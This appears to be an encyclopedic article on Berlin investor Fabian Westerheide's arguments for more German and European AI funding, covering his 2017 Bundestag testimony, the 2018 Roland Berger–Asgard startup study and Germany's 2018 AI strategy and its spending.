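# Fabian Westerheide's calls for a strategic German and European AI policy

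## Fabian Westerheide and the state of AI policy in early 2018

Fabian Westerheide is a Berlin investor in artificial intelligence (AI) companies. Since the late 2010s he has argued that Germany and the European Union must put far more money, talent and computing power into AI, or they will depend on the United States and China for it. He has made this case before a committee of the German parliament, at his own conference, in interviews and in a 2024 book. A version of it also appears in *Artificial Intelligence*, a plan for European startups that the consultancy Roland Berger published with his firm, Asgard, in May 2018. Because the two firms published the plan jointly, its wording is not his alone.

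### An investor with a public role

Westerheide came to AI from startup finance. He told Unicorn Nest, a website on startup fundraising, that he helped launch the Berlin fund Point Nine Capital in 2010–2011, left to run a company himself, and turned to AI in 2014 because he found plenty of good ideas there but no money. That year he founded Asgard, also called Asgard Capital, to invest in AI companies. He told the site that the starting capital came from himself, his friends and his family. *Fabian Westerheide*, a page on the Rise of AI conference website, describes Asgard as the investment arm of a family holding company.

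Fabian Westerheide hosts the Berlin conference Rise of AI with Veronika Westerheide. According to the organisers' Eventbrite profile, *AI for Humans GmbH*, he started it in 2014 with ten participants, who met to discuss the "Singularity" (the idea that machines will one day surpass human intelligence). Champions Speakers, an agency that takes bookings for him, dates the conference to 2016. Both dates could be right if a small meeting grew into a conference. Rise of AI's *News and Pressroom* reports 230 guests in Berlin and about 1,300 online in 2023.

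Westerheide's best-documented public role is at the Bundesverband Deutsche Startups, the German startup association. The Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2017), a list of expert witnesses, lists him as the association's coordinator for artificial intelligence. Only Champions Speakers gives a starting year, 2016. He testified in that role to the committee on digital policy on 22 March 2017, and the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 85. Sitzung* (2017) records his testimony verbatim.

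The evidence that he advises governments is much weaker. The Eventbrite profile lists the European Commission, the German parliament and a "Chinese ministry of technology" among his clients, and Cyber Security Speakers' *Fabian J. G. Westerheide*, another booking page, calls him an adviser on AI strategy to the Commission and the German government. These descriptions come from him and his agents and give no dates or assignments. An official document confirms only the 2017 hearing. The more than 100 lectures and 50 guest articles that CSA Speakers' *Fabian Westerheide* credits to him are similarly unconfirmed. Schmeiss (2019) did, however, interview him as an investor and AI expert for *The German AI startup landscape*, written for a Berlin research institute. According to Champions Speakers, he became a founding partner of another investment firm, AI.FUND, in 2023.

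### Venture capital, compute and technological sovereignty

Venture capital, a term that recurs in Westerheide's argument, is money that investors put into young companies in return for a share of ownership. Westerheide told Unicorn Nest that Asgard's cheques have ranged from €50,000 to a couple of million euros, with an average of a few hundred thousand. If Asgard pays €300,000 for a tenth of a new company, the company is worth €3 million on paper. To earn the tenfold return he hopes for, Asgard needs someone to buy the company for about €30 million, or more if later investors have reduced Asgard's share. Many companies never reach that price, and then, he said, an investor is happy to get anything back.

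Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. Westerheide told the committee that AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, had packed 100 human years of play into two years by playing against itself, and that it won through diligence more than intelligence. That much practice requires chip time and power. In *Fragenkatalog für das Fachgespräch zum Thema „Künstliche Intelligenz“ des Ausschusses Digitale Agenda*, his written answers for the same hearing, Westerheide (2017) asked for more capital, more university science, closer ties between researchers and new companies, and the release of data, but not yet for computing capacity. Bitkom's *Deutsche Startups und das KI-Paradox* (2025), a later paper from Germany's digital industry association, has a separate section on compute.

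Technological sovereignty is the ability of a country or the EU to build, run or replace the technology it depends on without another state's or foreign firm's consent. A German carmaker that buys its self-driving software from an American supplier lacks sovereignty in this sense if the supplier or the US government can cut the software off and the carmaker has no replacement. *Europe and AI* (Brattberg, Csernatoni and Rugova, 2020) quotes the EU commissioner Thierry Breton on the need to "work on our technological sovereignty", which shows that the phrase had reached the European Commission by then.

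In 2017 Westerheide linked this worry about control to one about values. In his written answers, he asked the members whether they wanted to live in a world where their car thinks Chinese and their phone stands for American values. The two worries call for different remedies. A parliament can partly protect values by writing rules for how a foreign system must behave on its territory, but rules do not help much if the supplier leaves.

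### What he stands to gain

Westerheide profits if governments do what he asks. Public money for AI startups helps the companies that Asgard partly owns survive and raise their next funding round, and it increases the value of Asgard's shares. Public contracts bring those companies revenue. He did not hide this connection from parliament. Two of his examples were companies from his own portfolio, one that makes software for answering customers' e-mails and one that plans routes for drone swarms. When the questions turned to weapons, he said he could not speak openly because some of his companies were developing products in that area. He also complained that reporting to BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, was a full-time job for one person.

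His main proposal that day was a European fund of 50 billion euros that would invest whenever private investors did. He named the High-Tech Gründerfonds, a German startup fund that works this way, as the model. The design suits someone in his position because it doubles what private investors put in and lets them choose the companies. A state fund that picked its own companies would compete with Asgard for the best ones.

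All this is a reason to check his figures, but it does not refute his claim that European AI companies lack capital. He told Unicorn Nest that he looks at some 800 AI projects a year, so he is well placed to notice a shortage. Researchers reached similar conclusions in the same period. Harhoff, Heumann and colleagues (2018), in *Eckpunkte einer nationalen Strategie für Künstliche Intelligenz*, argued that Germany could hold its own in the long run only as part of a European approach. A month later, Harhoff and Heumann (2018), in *Mehr Kapital für die besten Köpfe*, called for massive public support.

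Some of his numbers are doubtful. He told the committee, without giving a source, that such investments returned 30 percent a year. At that rate, money grows about tenfold in nine years. He told Unicorn Nest that one company can return about that much if it goes well, but a fund's return also includes its losses on companies that fail.

Westerheide ranked Germany fourth in the world, behind the United States, China and Britain, on research, funding and new companies combined. Frank Kirchner of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) replied that he did not know where fourth place came from, and that in science Germany was at least in the top three. Kirchner had a stake too, since he was asking for costly research facilities at the time. Westerheide's written answers listed roughly 1,000 AI firms in the United States, 200 in Britain, 100 in Germany, 60 in France, and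 an unknown but similarly large number in China as in the United States. They left out Israel, Canada and Japan. When Asgard and Roland Berger counted startups more widely a year later, Germany came eighth, which strengthened his case for a strategic AI policy, at least on that measure.

Westerheide also greatly understated investment in AI when he said that "over 2 billion" euros had gone into the field in recent years, much of it in the United States. Brattberg and colleagues put investment in North America at €12.1–18.6 billion for 2016 alone, though they warn that analysts define AI differently and that the amounts are hard to compare.

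### What governments had in place by spring 2018

In March 2017 Westerheide complained that Europe, and Germany in particular, paid too little political attention to AI. Fourteen months later, that was no longer a fair description. The table follows the summary in the 2018 startup plan, so it partly reflects his own firm's view of the competition.

| Government | Announcement | Main figure | What the figure counts |
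| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | Next Generation AI Development Plan, July 2017 | RMB 400 billion ($59.1 billion) by 2025 | Target size of the domestic AI industry |
| United States | National AI R&D Strategic Plan, October 2016 | $1.2 billion in 2016 | One year of federal spending on unclassified research |
| France | President Macron's national strategy, 2018 | €1.5 billion | Promised public money |
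| European Commission | Outline of a European strategy, April 2018 | €20 billion over 2018–2020 | Hoped-for total from the EU, member states and companies |
| Germany | Coalition agreement, early 2018 | None | Promise of a national master plan |

The last column shows that the sums measure different things, so ranking governments by them would be a mistake. China's figure is an industrial target, with an interim target of RMB 150 billion for 2020. The plan also aimed for China to catch up with the United States by 2020 and become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Actual funding came from several levels of the state. Roland Berger and Asgard list research centres costing $2.3 billion in Beijing and $5 billion in Tianjin, and a $301 million grant from the city of Guangzhou to CloudWalk, a face-recognition company. That grant was roughly a sixth of what Macron promised for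 all of France. Chinese companies also had a home market largely closed to foreign rivals.

The American position depended much less on a government plan. By the two firms' figures, the United States attracted 66 percent of private investment in AI, and Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon together bought close to 40 AI startups between 2010 and 2018. Westerheide did see a role for the state there, and in parliament he gave the example of the self-driving car. He said that DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered prize money for a vehicle that could finish a course on its own, university teams built the vehicles, and Google bought the result. He said German companies were too stingy to make such purchases.

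France moved first among the large EU countries. Macron's strategy followed a report by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani, and Macron also wanted a European budget for AI and a European counterpart to DARPA. France called its strategy "AI for humanity". Bareis and Katzenbach (2018) compared the French, American and Chinese strategies and found that all three countries wanted to be top research hubs and economic leaders, but that their approaches and values differed and drew on familiar national stories. In Berlin, Steier, a Christian Democrat who handled AI in the Bundestag, welcomed Macron's announcement and wanted AI to have priority in German research and economic policy too.

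The European Commission followed on 25 April 2018 with an appeal to many funders for €20 billion. reframe[Tech], a German project on algorithms and the public good, put the EU's own pledge at €1.5 billion by 2020 and called the rest a "vague plan". Twenty-five European countries signed a declaration to cooperate on AI. The Commission and the European Investment Fund also started VentureEU, which invests in venture capital funds. The EU provided €400 million, and the hope was that private investors would bring the total to €2.1 billion. Roland Berger and Asgard noted that critics feared Brussels would end up merely coordinating national strategies.

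The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), founded in 1988, employed 519 researchers, with a budget of €41 million in 2015. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft ran 69 institutes for applied research, one of which had an AI department. Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats had agreed to write a master plan for AI over the summer of 2018, finish it in the autumn, and set up a research centre with France. They did not say how much they would spend on AI until the national strategy that November.

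### The claim in its general form

Westerheide argues that Europe has the research and the industry but lacks capital, scale and a common plan. "We have everything we need," he told the Bundestag, referring to the universities and the people who want to start companies, but the flow of money had stalled. In his written answers, he said that large companies buy research results from German institutes such as DFKI and Fraunhofer and then leave them unused. He wanted the results to go straight to startups, with the large companies coming in later as partners, investors or buyers.

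Westerheide emphasizes scale because he thinks each digital market has one winner. In his view, an AI system improves with use, so a product that reaches the market six months early may gain the equivalent of years of experience over its rivals, which leads to monopolies. This is the most contestable step in his argument. His own list of the world's leading AI providers in 2017 had six entries, including the Swedish company Spotify. Dieter Janecek, a Green member of the committee, doubted that Google could take over the car industry or even wanted to. The premise is also hard to reconcile with the fund Westerheide proposed, because matching the choices of many private investors would spread money over many losing companies if each market had room for only one winner.

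Westerheide argued that a national solution was insufficient and that Europe should have its own AI agency and agree on its strategies first. The 2018 startup plan went further, proposing a single European plan in place of coordinated national ones. Brattberg and colleagues later described much the same problems of fragmented markets and weak investment, but they took their startup numbers from the 2018 count and so do not confirm it independently. They were less hopeful about a solution, writing that France, Germany and other member states had tried for decades to create national champions in technology, "usually with little impact".

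## The 2018 plan for European AI startups

Westerheide's own firm, Asgard, collected the startup data used in the 2018 plan, and Roland Berger analysed it. The two firms presented the result as the first comprehensive worldwide survey of AI startups. They used it to argue that Europe had plenty of young AI companies but no single European country had enough, so the EU needed one plan instead of 28 national ones.

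### How Asgard counted

Asgard began with about 7,500 companies taken from commercial databases such as Crunchbase, country-specific lists and its own research. It removed businesses that had closed and searched for key terms to confirm that the others used AI, which left 3,465. To qualify, a company had to make AI itself as its main product or service, so startups that built a service on somebody else's AI did not count.

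Asgard also left out corporate research departments, firms that made only hardware, and startups that another company had bought. DeepMind, the London laboratory behind AlphaGo, did not count for Britain because Google had owned it since 2014. AI work at Siemens and Volkswagen did not count for Germany, and work inside Google and Baidu did not count for the United States and China. Roland Berger and Asgard warned that the quality of local data varied and that their figures could not describe any country's startups "with scientific certainty".

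| Country or region | AI startups | Share of world total | Startups per million people | Average deal in 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1,393 | 40% | 4.3 | $10 million |
| Europe | 769 | 22% | – | – |
| China | 383 | 11% | 0.3 | $36 million |
| Israel | 362 | 10% | 41 | – |
| United Kingdom | 245 | 7% | 3.7 | – |
| France | 109 | 3% | 1.6 | $3 million |
| Germany | 106 | 3% | 1.3 | $2 million |

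The per-person column uses rounded populations for 2018. Germany had 106 AI startups and about 83 million inhabitants, or 1.3 startups per million. The United States had 4.3 per million (1,393 startups, 327 million people), and Israel had 41 (362 startups, 8.9 million people), about 32 times Germany's rate. Finland, with 45 startups and 5.5 million people, had about twice as many per person as the United States, but nobody would conclude that Finland led the United States in AI. The per-person figures show how readily people in a country start AI companies, not how much those companies can do.

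Europe would still rank second without Britain, which supplied almost a third of its AI startups. The remaining 524, a few of them in other countries outside the EU, such as Switzerland, still put it well ahead of China. The complaint about fragmentation also has some support, since the San Francisco region alone had 596 AI startups and Berlin had 56.

### Cars, energy and Westerheide's comments

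Roland Berger's press release *AI startups as innovations drivers* (2018) includes Westerheide's comments on the study. He thought Europe had to produce AI champions and adopt AI quickly enough to keep up with early adopters in America and Asia. He said he would have expected Europe to have an unusually high share of startups in robotics, connected devices and self-driving cars, because he considered these leading European technologies. The data did not show this, which he thought raised the question of whether mature European industries could adapt and keep their lead.

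Robotics made up 5 percent of AI startups in Europe and 6 percent worldwide. Connected devices made up 4 percent in both, and self-driving cars 1 percent in both. When Roland Berger sorted the companies by industry, the car industry had 1 percent in Europe and worldwide, and energy had 2 percent in Europe and 1 percent worldwide. So Europe was not behind the rest of the world in cars or energy, and its shares were weak only relative to the weight of these industries in the European economy.

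The numbers are also very small, since one percent of 769 companies is about eight. The study gave each company a single main industry, so a startup that sold image recognition to both carmakers and hospitals could easily have been counted among the 35 percent of European companies in the general category.

Westerheide's worry also assumes that an industry adopts AI through startups. German carmakers and their suppliers employ many AI specialists themselves. Interface's *Germany's AI Divide* (2026), a data study by a Berlin think tank, puts about 6,500 AI professionals in the German car sector. Including industrial and electronics manufacturing brings the total to nearly 18,000, or 15 percent of the country's AI workforce. These figures don't show whether the companies use their specialists well, and Interface warns of talent gaps in the car industry through 2030. But they do weaken the inference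 that an industry with few startups has missed AI.

### From the number of companies to their strength

In a count of startups, a two-person company in Berlin counts as much as SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that had raised more than $100 million in a single funding round. According to the plan, no European AI startup had raised that much in one round by May 2018.

If every startup in the count had raised exactly one average-sized round in 2017, the American companies would have raised $13.9 billion in total, the Chinese $13.8 billion, the French $327 million and the German $212 million. China would have raised nearly as much as the United States with little more than a quarter as many startups, because its average deal was much larger. Germany's average deal was smaller, so with a thirteenth as many startups as the United States it would have raised only about a sixty-sixth as much. These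 totals are not estimates of real funding, because many startups raised nothing that year.

A few large companies can dominate an average. The appliedAI Institute's *German AI Startup Landscape (2018)* listed 132 German AI startups, of which only 51 had raised money. The online lender Kreditech alone accounted for €430 million, or 53 percent of the total raised. The average per funded company was roughly €16 million with Kreditech and less than €8 million without it.

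Roland Berger's *The road to AI* (2019), a joint study with the French startup association France Digitale, supports Westerheide's complaint about capital much better than the 2018 ranking does. In 2018 European AI startups closed 983 deals and American ones 510, but the Europeans raised $3 billion and the Americans $4.5 billion. In the first half of 2019 Europe again had more deals, 516 against 378, but fell further behind in funding, raising $2.4 billion against $9.1 billion.

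The number of European AI startups depends heavily on who counts them. Roland Berger and France Digitale found 2,261 in 30 European countries for Roland Berger's *Joining the dots* (2018), which appeared five months after the plan. That was almost three times Asgard's figure. The London investor MMC Ventures checked 2,830 European companies labelled as AI companies, and the business school HEC Paris reports that only 1,580 of them fit the definition. HEC Paris adds that companies with the label can attract 15 to 50 percent more funding than other technology firms, which gives founders a reason to apply it loosely.

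Newer figures do not show which country has the most AI startups either. In 2025, Interface found 2,469 German AI companies in the Dealroom database. France Digitale counted 751 French AI startups at the end of 2024, and Entrepreneur Middle East's *France Has the Most AI Startups in Europe* ranked France first based on that count. Because the definitions differ, the increase from 106 to 2,469 does not measure Germany's growth since 2018.

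### Whose proposals they are

The recommendations fill more than a third of the study, and it is hard to tell how many are Westerheide's. The study carries both firms' names, but the press release attributes the proposals to Roland Berger. The German version of the release, Roland Berger's *Start-ups sind die wichtigsten Innovatoren für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), credits "experts" of the consultancy. Both versions quote Westerheide on the findings, while Axelle Lemaire, a Roland Berger partner, argues for a unified plan. She was previously France's secretary of state for digital affairs, which may explain why so many of the chapter's models are French.

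The sums in the plan are far smaller than the €50 billion fund that Westerheide had asked the Bundestag for a year earlier. The largest new commitment is €1 billion a year. Asgard stood to gain from the plan, since it was about to raise €100 million from outside investors for AI startups.

### A European status for startups

The first proposal is a legal status called "Young European Startup" (YES!). Roland Berger and Asgard argued that EU support programmes targeted small and medium-sized businesses in general, whereas a startup needs large investments early and plans to grow fast. Companies with YES! status would get special tax and social rules, access to European support programmes and easier recruitment across borders. Advice offices in every member state would explain the local law to them. The most promising companies would also receive a "European Tech Pass", which would give them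 access to EU and national funding and to visas for foreign team members.

Part of the proposal concerns stock options, which let employees buy shares later at a price fixed today. Startups offer them because they often cannot match the salaries of large firms. An engineer with options on 1,000 shares at €5 gains €45,000 before tax if the shares later sell for €50. Each country taxes and regulates such schemes differently, and the two firms wanted all of Europe to adopt the French scheme.

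The EU's closest attempt since then is EU Inc, a proposed company form also known as the "28th regime" because it would exist alongside the 27 national systems. Oren (2026), in *EU Moves to Create a Single Corporate Framework to Boost European Startups*, describes a voluntary form that founders could register online within 48 hours for at most €100, and traces the idea to the reports on the single market by Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta. Like YES! status, EU Inc would let a startup operate across the EU under common rules. The 2018 proposal would also have tied YES! status to public funding and visas.

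EU Inc is not yet law. The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, adopted its negotiating position on 23 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *EU Inc*, 2026). Four days later, Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026) called adoption that year difficult. Euronews then reported that the plan had stalled in the European Parliament because parties and unions feared for workers' rights. Roland Berger and Asgard had foreseen a dispute over tax, and suggested that a smaller group of willing countries could go ahead. They did not foresee the dispute over labour law, which concerns much the same issues as the "social arrangements" of YES! status that they left for later.

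### More money, and more European buyers

In the plan, the two firms argued that AI startups need more capital than other startups because they must pay for data, computing power and scarce specialists before they have much to sell. The firms wanted some of this capital to come from large European companies, which took part in only 10 to 20 percent of startup funding deals. Common tax rules for these companies' investments would make it easier for, say, a German insurer to invest in a Spanish startup. The firms also wanted pension funds and sovereign funds to invest.

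The plan, though meant to create European champions, also called for big companies to buy more startups outright. Investors put money in more readily when they can expect to sell. But Roland Berger found in a 2019 study that 42 percent of the firms that bought European and Israeli AI startups between 2014 and 2019 were American, and only 10.5 percent were German. Unless European companies start buying more, better prospects for a sale may simply mean more sales to the United States. Their caution is understandable, since the same study cites a 70 percent failure rate for technology acquisitions.

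Under the plan, public money would mostly buy shares in startups. Loans suit companies with steady revenue, which AI startups usually lack. The European Investment Fund, the EU body that backs venture capital, would invest alongside private investors, decide in less than a month and wait more than five years for a return. It would have no country quotas. The plan treats compute as one cost among several and calls computing capacity "largely accessible". It includes nothing like the AI gigafactories that the EU later planned.

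The EU has since moved in this direction with the European Innovation Council, which it fully launched in 2021 with a budget of about €10 billion through 2027. The council gives grants and also buys shares in young technology companies through its own fund.

### An agency modelled on DARPA

The plan also calls for a European Innovation Agency that would work like DARPA, but it is a little inconsistent about whether this should be a new body. One heading calls for a new agency, while the text below it advises against another organisation and proposes that the European Innovation Council, then still in preparation, take on the role.

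The agency would publish problems and let startups propose solutions, whereas EU programmes usually publish calls for projects on broad themes. It would fund a few large efforts and stop those that were failing. A quarter of the EU's research and innovation budget would go to projects chosen on quality alone, with no record of how many each country had won. Governments would find this hard to accept, because many of them watch closely how much of their contribution comes back.

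The two firms wanted at least €1 billion a year for AI out of a proposed research budget of €23 billion. That was ambitious by American standards. By their own figures, DARPA and the US National Science Foundation had together spent $300–400 million a year on AI programmes.

The European Innovation Council partly resembles this agency. It employs programme managers, as DARPA does, but its budget averages about €1.4 billion a year for all fields of technology. It also lacks a military customer, whereas DARPA's projects have the Pentagon as a possible buyer. According to the plan itself, this made the model hard to transfer. A newer programme is closer to DARPA in this respect. The Council of the EU's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation* (2026) announced €115 million for smaller companies that develop new defence products. In total, that is about a ninth of what the plan wanted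 for AI each year.

### Founders, engineers and researchers

Roland Berger and Asgard called recruitment the main obstacle to startups' growth. They proposed a European startup visa modelled on the French Tech Ticket, which gave foreign founders a residence permit for themselves and their families, money to help them settle in, a place in a startup incubator and help dealing with the authorities. Roland Berger called for the visa again in 2019, along with common rules for employee share options.

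The Blue Card, the EU's existing residence permit for skilled workers, requires a qualified job offer. It helps a startup hire an engineer from India but does little for an Indian engineer who wants to found a company in Berlin. Germany issued 72 percent of all Blue Cards in 2024, according to Interface.

Interface counts about 117,000 AI professionals in Germany, twice as many as in Italy, which has the EU's second-largest AI workforce. Of those in Berlin, 38 percent took their first degree abroad. The figures come from online career profiles sorted by a language model, which classified 80 of 100 test profiles correctly, so the total is approximate. Still, the figures suggest that Germany can attract AI specialists.

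Keeping AI talent is harder. Interface reports that more AI talent leaves Germany for Switzerland, Britain and the United States than arrives from those countries. In a 2025 survey of people living abroad, Germany ranked 42nd out of 46 countries overall, and last for housing, administration, digital life and language. A startup visa would not change much of this. Interface recommends English-speaking public offices, language courses at work and more housing. It also wants the government to judge its success by how many people are still in the country after five years.

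The last set of proposals concerns researchers who want to start companies. The plan would let them move freely between universities and firms and keep most of the rights to their inventions. Universities would count founding a company in a researcher's favour, and laboratories might have to cooperate with startups to receive EU money. Westerheide had complained to the Bundestag about research that large companies bought and never used, and these proposals address that problem more directly than a visa or a company form would. Eight years later, Interface still says that the commercial value of German AI research depends on the step from university to industry.

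## Germany's 2018 AI strategy and Westerheide's view of German policy

Angela Merkel's cabinet adopted the German AI strategy at a retreat in Potsdam on 15 November 2018, six months after Roland Berger and Asgard had called for a single European plan. The government promised €3 billion up to 2025, most of it for research. Westerheide's main proposal to the Bundestag in 2017 had been a much larger European fund for companies.

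### What the cabinet adopted

The ministries for research, economic affairs and labour wrote the strategy together, as the German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) records. They held six expert forums and received 109 comments in an online consultation, according to de.digital's *Federal Government adopts Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018).

The official announcement, the Bundesregierung's *AI*, lists three aims: to make Germany and Europe leaders in developing and using AI, to have the technology serve the common good, and to give it a firm ethical and legal place in society through broad public debate. The government derived twelve fields of action from these aims. Merkel said that Germany's prosperity and its ability to defend European values and privacy depended on leadership in AI. Westerheide had made much the same link in 2017 when he asked about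 the car that thinks Chinese.

The government expected companies to match its €3 billion, for a total of €6 billion. It planned at least 100 new professorships, wanted research results to reach industry faster, and offered some venture capital and loans for startups. Westerheide had asked for several of these measures. He had also wanted a European agency to assess the effects and safety of AI, but the government planned a German observatory to monitor its effects, especially on work.

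### "Gambling with our future"

No direct comment by Westerheide on the strategy has been found, either from the weeks after its adoption or from 2019. The closest is a 2019 interview with Jessica Schmeiss, then a researcher at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin. In the passage that the institute published to announce the interview, he said that "we are gambling with our future in Germany" because the country needed more AI firms that develop solutions for its existing industry and was missing this trend. He did not mention the government in that passage, so he may have meant founders, investors and manufacturers as much as ministers.

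The remark fits his surprise in 2018 that Europe had so few AI startups in robotics and self-driving cars. There is a good case for building on existing industry. A German startup can hardly overtake Google in web search, but it could supply a machine-tool maker, which has years of data on how its machines fail and may prefer a nearby supplier.

The study for which Schmeiss interviewed Westerheide suggests instead that Germany already had many AI firms that worked for established businesses. In that study, *Demystifying AI*, Schmeiss and Friederici (2020) sorted 139 German AI startups by how much new value their products create and how many industries can use them. Some products improve an existing process, such as software that reads handwritten forms for banks and insurers. Others meet a new need, such as a fitness app that learns from its user and adapts its advice. About two thirds of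 the startups belonged to the first group, according to *Quo vadis* (Schmeiss and Friederici 2019).

Schmeiss and Friederici (2019) also drew a different conclusion about funding in *Understanding 'AI Made in Germany'*. They thought that improvements to existing processes usually sell quickly, but doubted that these improvements would transform much or stand up to international competition. They argued that entirely new products had the most potential and should get the largest share of funding.

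Westerheide and the researchers can both be right about the facts, because some existing processes are not industrial. For example, one of the companies he had presented to the Bundestag makes software for answering customers' e-mails, which improves office work but not factory production. Location may also matter, since Berlin and Munich had 65 percent of the startups, while much of German industry is elsewhere, for instance in Baden-Württemberg. The disagreement about funding remains, because Westerheide wanted AI companies that fit Germany's existing economy, while Schmeiss and Friederici worried that such companies would leave that economy largely unchanged.

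### How much money was enough

In June 2018, while the ministries were still preparing the strategy, the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) published its own demands in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018). The association was three months old and had just over 50 member companies. It wanted at least €5 billion more a year for AI startups and smaller firms, €1 billion a year for a European programme of high-risk projects modelled on DARPA, and €1 billion a year for joint projects between AI companies and established industry. Westerheide did not sign the foreword, and the chapters on education and public awareness name other authors, so the demands are the association's, even where they resemble his.

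The association's demands add up to at least €7 billion a year. The strategy's €3 billion, spread over 2019 to 2025, comes to about €430 million a year, or a sixteenth of that. The comparison is a little unfair, since the association was counting private venture capital and European programmes as well as German public money. With the private money the government hoped for, the strategy reaches about €860 million a year, which is still only an eighth of the demand.

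It was still a large increase. The association, citing Harhoff and colleagues, put existing federal funding for AI at roughly €27 million a year for 2018–2021. If that is right, the government planned to spend about 16 times as much as before.

Bitkom also thought the sum too small. Its president, Achim Berg, said that €3 billion over six years, or €500 million a year, fell far short of the importance the government itself attached to AI. In the same statement, Bitkom (2018) praised the 100 professorships and warned against spending billions on basic research only to forbid the use of the results.

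The government defended the sum in a written answer to the Greens in the Bundestag in February 2019. It pointed out that the €3 billion excluded spending by the German states and by companies, and that most American federal money for AI was in the defence budget (Bundesregierung, 2019). These are fair reasons to be wary of simple rankings. But the answer also raises a doubt about the €3 billion itself, because the government had not yet decided how to divide it between new and existing measures, and was also counting it towards a separate target for research spending.

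The strategy's warmest reception came from science. In the Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft's *Helmholtz begrüßt die neue Strategie der Bundesregierung zu Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2018), its president, Otmar Wiestler, called the planned research centres a very important step. Helmholtz, Germany's largest research organisation, could expect to benefit, just as the AI Association's members would have gained from more startup funding. The strategy's funding was modest by the standards of German research policy, as Helmholtz alone had a budget of more than €4 billion for a single year.

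### A strategy without priorities

The Greens criticized the 2018 strategy on different grounds in a list of written questions. Dieter Janecek, who had questioned Westerheide's fears about Google in 2017, was among the members who submitted them. The Greens accepted much of the strategy's description of the problem but said it lacked clear priorities, goals with dates, and indicators to show whether the government had reached them. They also found it unclear exactly where the €3 billion would go.

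The government answered that AI was developing too fast for anyone to predict which uses would matter most, and that setting priorities would "rather narrow options". This argument is reasonable when applied to basic research, but weaker for a plan that was also meant to bring AI into particular industries. A ministry that wants carmakers or hospitals to use AI has to decide which data, rules and buyers to deal with first.

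In the plan, the government wanted AI trainers to make at least 1,000 contacts with smaller companies a year, and it promised 50 model applications for the environment. These targets count activities, so the government could meet the first one without any company changing how it works.

The Greens also asked whether the plan needed a dedicated body to carry it out, as in Britain. The government saw no need because, with so many ministries involved, it considered ordinary coordination between them appropriate. It had not agreed on the strategy with the states, which run most of Germany's universities.

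In the first budget, for 2019, the three ministries had set aside about €92 million for the strategy. The budget contained another €50 million for AI and permission to commit €450 million for later years, but the ministries could not use either until they agreed on a joint plan. Even with the €50 million, the total was about €142 million, a third of the yearly average that the €3 billion implied.

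That February the research ministry told the Bundestag that Germany was to become the world's leading location for AI, according to the Bundesregierung's *Bulletin Nr. 20-1* (2019), but nobody had defined what "leading" would mean. In its review of the first year, *Zwischenbericht Ein Jahr KI-Strategie* (2019), the Bundesregierung cited the number of scientific publications, by which Germany ranked fifth, behind China, the United States, Japan and Britain.

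### What became of the money

Bitkom's managing director, Bernhard Rohleder, called the first year disappointing. He said that the money had had almost no effect and that universities had advertised only 30 of the 100 professorships. Bitkom (2019) still thought the budget was too small, and Rohleder pointed to a $100 billion programme under discussion in the United States. But the government had already promised to pay for the professorships he cited.

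In 2020 the government raised the budget to €5 billion as part of its pandemic recovery package. It updated the strategy that December to strengthen Germany's competitive position in AI research, development and use (Bundesregierung, 2020). The update gave more weight to the pandemic, climate protection and European cooperation.

By May 2023 the government had spent €1.28 billion on the strategy, according to the KI Bundesverband (2023). The table shows the main sums as yearly averages, counting from January 2019.

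| Sum | Period | Average per year | Whose money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €3 billion, original plan | 2019–2025 | €430 million | Federal government |
| €6 billion, with hoped-for private match | 2019–2025 | €860 million | Federal government and companies |
| €5 billion, after the 2020 increase | 2019–2025 | €710 million | Federal government |
| €1.28 billion, actually spent | January 2019–May 2023 | €290 million | Federal government |
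| AI Association's demand of June 2018 | Every year | At least €7 billion | Germany, EU and private investors |

At an even pace, the government would have spent about €1.9 billion of the original €3 billion by May 2023, or about €3.2 billion of the increased €5 billion budget. It was therefore behind even the original plan, which investors had called too small. To spend the full €5 billion by the end of 2025, it would have had to spend €1.4 billion a year after May 2023, five times as much as before.

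These calculations make the delay look somewhat worse than it was. Research programmes rarely spend evenly, because a ministry first has to invite and select applications, and then pays the grants over several years. Some of the unspent money had probably already been promised to projects. The figure also comes from an association that wanted more spending on its members. Still, a slow start alone can hardly explain why three quarters of the €5 billion remained unspent after more than four of the seven years.

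In 2018 the association had asked for billions. Five years later it said that Germany had more trouble carrying out strategies than writing good ones, and it complained that ministries spread money over many small measures of their own. It still wanted more money and criticised the cuts to AI spending in the draft budget for 2024, although a ministry has a weak case for a larger budget if it has not spent its last one.

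### A small budget or slow execution

The three ministries evaluated the strategy in 2023 and 2024 and asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to compare Germany with others. The OECD's 2024 review supports parts of both complaints. It praised German research and the country's supercomputers but noted that it was still unknown how many companies could use these computers. It also found that AI startups had too little venture capital, and that both investors and officials buying AI systems were reluctant to take risks. Promising startups might move abroad for lack of funds.

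The OECD also found that ministries ran their own AI initiatives under their own rules without central coordination, which created some risk of duplicated work, and that the states moved at different speeds. It wanted the chancellery to take charge and the strategy to focus on the sectors where AI would matter most. Five years earlier, the Greens had asked for priorities and questioned the coordination between ministries, but the government had rejected both points.

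Problems with execution explain the federal programme's shortfall better than a lack of money does. Doubling the €3 billion in 2018 would not have made universities hire professors faster or ministries agree sooner on a joint plan. The government increased the funding in 2020, but by 2023 it had not spent even the original sum.

A narrower version of the investors' complaint still holds, because most of the strategy's money was for research and startups would have been short of capital even if the strategy had been executed perfectly. The OECD supports this part of Westerheide's argument more clearly than any other. It also agreed with him that Germany needs the scale of the EU to keep up with the United States and China. However, the OECD traced the shortage of capital partly to cautious habits, which public money does not necessarily change. A fund that invests only alongside private investors,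 as Westerheide proposed, cannot do much where private investors stay away.

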